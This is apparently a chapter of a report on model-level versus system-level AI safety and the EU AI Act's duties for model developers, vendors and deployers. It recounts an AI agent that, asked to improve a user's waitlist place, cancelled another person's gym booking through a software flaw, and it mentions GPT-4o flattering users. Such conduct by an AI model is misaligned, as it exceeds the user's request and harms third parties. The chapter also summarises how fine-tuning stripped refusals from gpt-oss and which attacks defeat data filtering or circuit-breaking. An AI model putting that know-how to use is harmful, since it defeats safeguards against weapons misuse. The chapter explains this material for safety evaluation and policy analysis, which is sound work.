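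Some capabilities are also dangerous in almost any setting. An ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon might be acceptable in a closely supervised laboratory, but it would be safe in few other settings. Such an ability draws on ordinary biology, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so it is hard to remove without losing useful knowledge, but it is still just as dangerous.

When a model acts for itself, a further problem is that it carries its dispositions (the ways it tends to pursue a goal) into each new system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved the user up to third. He had not asked for that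 and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

Lu and Bengio class the agent's willingness to reach its goal by an unwanted route as a model-level failure, which they also see in the 2026 test incidents, and the missing check in the booking software as a system-level failure. Fixing either would have prevented the harm. Fixing the software would protect the gym's customers from every agent and human cheat, while fixing the model would protect other businesses with the same weakness from that model. The agent used Claude, a closed model, so Claude's developer could still correct it. Lu and Bengio identify ten failure modes in recent incidents and class two as mainly model-level, five as system-level and three as both.

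Running a model on a user's own computer keeps their data away from the provider, but ekr (2026) warns in a working draft on AI security policy that the model may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it.

### Expected harm across many deployments

A simple formula helps to show when it is better to improve the model and when to improve one of the systems around it:

Expected harm = the sum, over all deployments, of uses × model failure rate × chance that the surroundings fail to stop the error

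Suppose an open-weight model answers questions about medicines, and 1 per cent of its answers give a dangerous dose. The surroundings fail if no pharmacist, filter or alert user stops a patient from taking that dose. The 1 per cent figure is invented.

| Deployment | Questions per year | Model failure rate | Chance that nothing stops the error | Patients harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain, where staff check answers | 200,000 | 1% | 2% | 40 |
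| Health app with a filter | 100,000 | 1% | 30% | 300 |
| 100 small websites | 500,000 in total | 1% | 60% | 3,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | | | 3,340 |

If the developer halves the model's failure rate before release, 1,670 fewer patients are harmed. A perfect filter in the health app would protect only 300, and a perfect filter on one of the small websites would protect 30. Improving the model prevents more harm because the harm is spread over many deployments, most of which have poor safeguards.

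Now suppose that the app handles a million questions a year and that there are only ten small websites. The app accounts for 3,000 of the harmed patients, the websites for 300 and the pharmacy chain for 40, so the total is again 3,340. Halving the model's failure rate still spares 1,670 patients, but improving the app's filter so that 3 per cent of errors get through instead of 30 per cent spares 2,700. Improving one deployment prevents more harm than improving the model when that deployment causes most of the harm and can prevent most of what it causes.

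A repair can also help fewer people if it comes after release. Suppose the developer in the first case halves the failure rate after release, and the pharmacy chain and the app install the new version but the websites never do. The improvement then saves 170 patients instead of 1,670. This is a strong reason to test an open-weight model thoroughly before publishing it.

### When the factors depend on each other

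The multiplication gives the right answer only if the last factor is the chance that the surroundings miss an error *given that this model has made it*. In symbols, P(model errs and check fails) = P(model errs) × P(check fails | model errs). Engineers who measure the check separately from the model can get the wrong total, as in the sepsis example.

Suppose the health app's filter is a second copy of the model. The app's engineers test it on dangerous answers they wrote themselves and find that it misses 30 per cent. But the filter has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks, so it misses 90 per cent of the model's own errors. With 100,000 questions a year, 900 patients come to harm, rather than the 300 the engineers would expect from their test.

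*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software development, where companies can now use one model to write a program, defend it and test it. The model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to introduce. Using a different model may help less than hoped. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed in the same cases. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

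Improving the model can also make people complacent, as Uber's test operators were. If halving the model's failure rate leads the pharmacists to relax and miss 4 per cent of errors instead of 2 per cent, the chain still harms 40 patients a year.

The formula fails more badly for deliberate misuse, because the person intending harm chooses the deployment. Suppose that 99 of 100 deployments block every harmful answer and one blocks none. On average, 1 per cent of harmful answers get through, but a determined criminal will use the unprotected deployment, where every harmful answer gets through. With open weights, criminals can set up an unprotected deployment themselves and retrain the model to stop refusing. The harm they can do then depends on the model's abilities and on obstacles elsewhere, such as the difficulty of obtaining laboratory materials.

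### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers tried to measure that limit before the company released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually test the version they release and report how often it refuses unsafe requests. Because an attacker can alter that version, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did not publish the altered versions.

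Further training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its general abilities. On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. An ordinary test of the released version would therefore have badly understated the danger.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the assessment. One, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, itself below High, on all but one of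 the internal biology tests, and about as well as o3 on outside tests. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and on simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The other question concerned marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models already available. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended this comparison the year before. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them, and the true marginal risk may be smaller than it looked.

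Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using marginal risk as a standard for release. If ten companies in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, the score rises by 30 points, even though each company can say that its own release adds little. A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop the series at some point.

Testing the model alone was a sound choice for this purpose, but it still relied on assumptions about the model's surroundings: the attacker's budget and skills, the absence of anyone to intervene, and the other models available. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks in place of steps in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier OpenAI study for measuring access to information when an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and their objection applies here too. The results support a judgement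 about one model in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

### Deep Ignorance: a safeguard inside the weights

Since attackers can easily remove refusals, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model may be a more durable approach. OpenAI reduced the share of some biological texts in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards). For some of them, they first removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents without harming the models' general abilities.

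They compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects.

| What the researchers did | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the unwanted subject | Held | Held |
| Retrained the model on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Retrained it on text about the unwanted subject | Held for up to 10,000 training steps | Failed much sooner |
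| Supplied a passage containing the answer | Failed | Held |
| Retrained it on the subject and supplied a passage | Failed | Failed |

The result for unrelated text matters because honest companies often retrain a model on their own documents without wanting to weaken it. With filtered data, the safeguard survived such retraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms and that a determined attacker could run more. They think good data on a dangerous subject would be harder to obtain than the extra training.

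Filtering failed when the missing information came from outside the model, because the model could still read and use facts it had never learned. A deployer who connects it to a search tool may supply what the developer left out, and no test of the weights alone would reveal this. The failure is less serious than it sounds, since someone who can find a passage by searching can also read it without a model. It would matter more if the model could combine many passages that a novice would not understand, but the experiment did not measure that.

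The researchers tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and similar methods, so their results may not carry over to larger models or practical skills. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but not simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. This leaves a gap in the case for model-level work, because the gym agent's fault was a tendency and Deep Ignorance offers no comparably durable way to remove one.

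*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers at which developers can restrict what a model does: its training data, its weights, and the guardrails of the system around it. The developer of an open-weight model can work on the data and the weights, but whoever runs each copy decides whether it has guardrails.

### Deciding before release

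How open a model is depends on its surroundings. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that publishes a language model for a minority dialect so that local teachers and developers can adapt it. The licence allows this, but the speakers may lack the computing power, or may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. Paris and Rismani therefore treat openness as a condition of the whole system, which can be lost over time if nobody maintains it. By this reasoning, the same release may be more open to an attacker than to a village school, because the attacker in OpenAI's test had millions of dollars to spend on altering a model and the school has almost nothing.

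The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers set their margin of safety with such differences in mind, because few safeguards remain available after release. It bases its estimate of harm on the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability the model provides and society's resilience. Testing the model can measure only the capability, so the developer has to estimate the other three without knowing who will use the model.

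Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model through a controlled service before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access tied to testable safety criteria, and would withhold any model that cannot be released safely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restrictions alone move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends several layers of protection, including tests before release, checks on hardware, and legal liability for companies that distribute models commercially.

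The objection is strongest when a similar model is already available elsewhere, because withholding another then achieves little. It is weaker for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, because delaying its release gives others time to strengthen their defences. To tell which case applies, a developer must measure what the model can do after someone has altered it and compare that with what other open models can do.

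## Models and systems in the EU AI Act

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know which products other people will build with them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, deals with this uncertainty by regulating models and systems separately. Companies that supply general-purpose models have different duties from companies that build models into products or use those products at work.

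### When a model becomes a system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output. The output may be a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision, and it must be able to affect the system's physical or digital surroundings. The system must have some autonomy, and it may adapt after release. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "machine" as hardware and software. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

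The requirement to infer excludes ordinary software that only follows rules people wrote. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude some systems that only speed up established methods such as logistic regression, and systems whose predictions a basic statistical rule could match. The first Epic sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, so the maker of a similar alarm might argue that the Act does not cover the alarm. The argument could fail, since the guidelines list diagnostic software trained on labelled medical images as an AI system. If it succeeded, the alarm would be exempt because its formula was simple, even though its hazards came from how hospital staff and the software affected each other.

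According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system by itself. It becomes one when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". This is a low threshold, since a model with a chat window meets it. A complete system under ISO/IEC/IEEE 24641 also needs the staff, facilities and services that keep it running. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes that the Act has no general definition of an AI model.

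The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing was used to train it. A general-purpose AI *system*, such as ChatGPT, is a product that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

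### Objectives and intended purpose

Older definitions of an AI system referred to goals set by people. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, describes an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had used the same phrase in 2019. In November 2023 the OECD changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", which the EU then adopted in the AI Act.

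The OECD gave its reasons in an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. Developers do not always write an objective down. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, but nothing in its software that mentions the rule's aim of avoiding accidents. A language model acquires objectives from the text it learns to imitate. A recommendation system gradually learns what each user likes, so its objective may not be fully known in advance. The OECD still traced all these objectives back to people, because somebody decided to develop the system.

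The April 2025 version of GPT-4o shows why the change was sensible. OpenAI did not intend the model to flatter users, but training on their approval helped to make it do so. The European Commission explains that implicit objectives can be deduced from a system's behaviour, which is close to Stafford Beer's advice to infer a system's purpose from what it does. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 also dropped purpose from its definition of a system in 2023.

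The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission distinguishes this purpose from the system's objectives with the example of an office assistant. The assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. Fulfilling that purpose also depends on the department's workflow, the data and the instructions for use.

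Many of the Act's duties depend on a product's intended purpose, because a company needs to know which rules apply before it sells the product, when it may not yet know how people will use it. However, a company can declare a harmless purpose and profit from a harmful one. The Act limits this partly by counting advertising as evidence of purpose and by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee.

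The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amended the Act, goes further for one kind of harm. It bans the sale of systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems with other purposes if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This second ban applies Beer's rule with a limit, since a single unforeseeable failure would not be enough to ban a general image generator.

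### People as parties with duties

The engineers' standard lets an analyst count an operator as an element of the system. On the Commission's reading, an AI system consists of hardware and software, and the people around it are parties with duties or people its outputs affect. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and others, so the deployer is its closest match for the engineers' operator.

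Leaving people out is practical because a company can check its software before selling it, but not the staff of customers it has not met. The United Nations forum made the same choice in its rules for driverless cars.

The Act defines a system narrowly, but it still requires providers of high-risk systems to do part of a system-level analysis by considering the people who use and oversee those systems. Under Article 9, a provider has to take account of the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A company in Uber's position could not have met these two articles by testing its perception software alone.

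### A recruitment tool, from developer to employer

Suppose a developer trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software vendor uses the model in a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An employer buys the tool to decide whom to interview. The Act classifies systems intended for recruitment as high-risk.

| Company | Role in the Act | What it must assess | What it must pass on |
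|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | The model's performance; also risks across the EU if the model has "systemic risk" | Documents about the model's capabilities, limitations and integration, to the vendor; fuller documents to the EU's AI Office on request |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse | Instructions that explain the tool's accuracy, its limits and how to oversee it |
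| Employer | Deployer | Whether the data it puts in suit the tool, and how the tool performs in use | Notice to applicants and workers; reports of serious problems to the vendor and the authorities |

A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, a developer cannot use its safeguards to argue that a model falls outside this category, but must count them among its measures for reducing the risk. This is consistent with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which attackers could remove a safeguard but keep the capability.

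The vendor has the broadest task, because it must consider the model, its own software and the employer's likely behaviour together. It can certify its own compliance because the Act does not require an outside body to check recruitment tools. The employer must follow the instructions and choose competent people with the authority to overrule the tool. Most private employers do not have to carry out the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services.

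### Hazards between the companies

The vendor may lack information it needs, such as how the model scored on tests for bias. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a developer must give companies that build on its model: the intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include test results, although the developer must include them in its fuller documents for the authorities.

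A written agreement could close this gap. Under the Omnibus, the vendor and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that release their tools or components under a free licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A developer whose model anyone can download would probably struggle to reach a written agreement with every vendor that uses it. The Act also excuses many open-source developers from supplying the standard documents, unless their model has systemic risk.

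The employer can create a hazard that neither supplier has seen. In an invented example, 400 equally qualified people apply, half from group A and half from group B. The tool's scores average 60 for group A and 58 for group B, and within each group they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The two-point difference may look small in the vendor's test report.

| Applicants whom recruiters consider | From group A | From group B | Selection rate for B compared with A |
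|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 108 | 92 | 15% lower |
| Top 40 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 30% lower |

The figures are averages over many such rounds. The model and the tool are identical in both rows, but the disadvantage to group B doubles when the employer draws up a shorter list, because a small shift in a group's average changes the share of its members above the line by a larger proportion near the top of the range. The vendor could find this hazard in advance only by asking how long its customers' shortlists are. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that deployers' actions can cause bias. The relevant provision allows deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to look for it.

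The short list also changes what kind of output the tool produces. The European Commission calls a suggested candidate a recommendation if people will evaluate the suggestion, and a decision if the software applies it automatically. If recruiters read only the top 40 applications, the other 360 applicants receive something very close to an automatic rejection, even if the vendor describes the tool as an aid to human judgement.

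Another hazard arises if the employer skips the vendor and asks a general chatbot to rank the applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces the rule that a company can take on a provider's duties, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for tests, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to put this in their terms. An employer who overlooked it could have all of a provider's duties without a right under Article 25 to the information needed to fulfil them.

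The vendor could also change the model itself. A company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the vendor would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become the provider under this test, far more than adapting a model to read applications normally takes.

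This threshold spares small firms a heavy burden, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed, because even well-meant fine-tuning can erode its safeguards. The vendor would still have to assess the finished tool, but nobody would have to repeat the developer's assessment for the modified model.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts other adequate means of showing compliance. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

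The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its principle of contextual risk assessment requires developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture around the model, other software that people may connect to it, and the computing power available when it runs. The chapter also lists sources of risk such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. Tests should resemble the expected conditions of use, so a developer that expects customers to give its model a web browser should test it with one.

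This comes closer to system-level analysis than the Act's definition of a model suggests. It also responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a model's safety depends on a context its tester cannot see, because the developer must at least write down the contexts it expects, though it still has to guess what they will be. A Code signatory that followed every measure could test whether its model can be used for hacking and never consider its use for a shortlist of 40 applicants.

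That omission is partly deliberate. The Code requires developers to examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but bias in one recruitment tool is mainly the vendor's responsibility. The transparency chapter commits signatories to answer the vendor's requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days.

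### Who is responsible when everyone is involved?

Widening a system's boundary can make responsibility harder to assign, because when an analysis finds many causes, each party can blame the others. If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the developer can point to the vendor's software, the vendor to the employer's short list, and the employer to the vendor's certificate. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

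Analysts can include everyone in an analysis without dividing one duty among them. The Act assigns separate duties by role, and one company's failure does not excuse another's. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that one company can provide the model and another the system, with obligations at both levels. If the vendor ignored the effect of short lists and the employer gave its recruiters no power to overrule the tool, both would be in breach.

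A company can also draw a narrow boundary to avoid responsibility. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the defence of Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system used up to three billion images. When regulators accused it of violating privacy, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. This was mainly because privacy laws differ, so the case does not show that the argument worked.

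The reply is weaker when every company does its duty and the combination still causes harm, as happened with the parts of the Mars Polar Lander. The vendor is then the best candidate for responsibility under the Act, because its risk assessment must cover the whole tool in use. But the vendor may be the smallest of the three companies, with little power to make a large developer reveal its test results or to inspect a customer's hiring practices.

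Supervision is also divided between authorities. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it generally also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. If the recruitment tool's vendor is independent of the model's provider, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. An official investigating a biased shortlist would need evidence from both, so the outcome depends partly on how well the two authorities cooperate.

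### What applies in late 2026

Most of the duties described above do not yet apply to the recruitment tool's vendor or the employer. The Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules include those on written agreements between vendors and their suppliers.

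| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, the first bans, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus later softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
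| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The developer must already document its model for the vendor, but the Act does not yet require the vendor to use those documents in a risk assessment. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply to the employer.

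During the first year of the Act's rules for models, the AI Office offered to work with signatories of the Code and to treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how strict it will be. Once the high-risk rules apply, companies that fail to give each other the required information will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

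If a vendor lawfully sells a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, that type of tool is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant design change. The model's developer could replace the model without changing the vendor's software, and applicants' scores could change suddenly.
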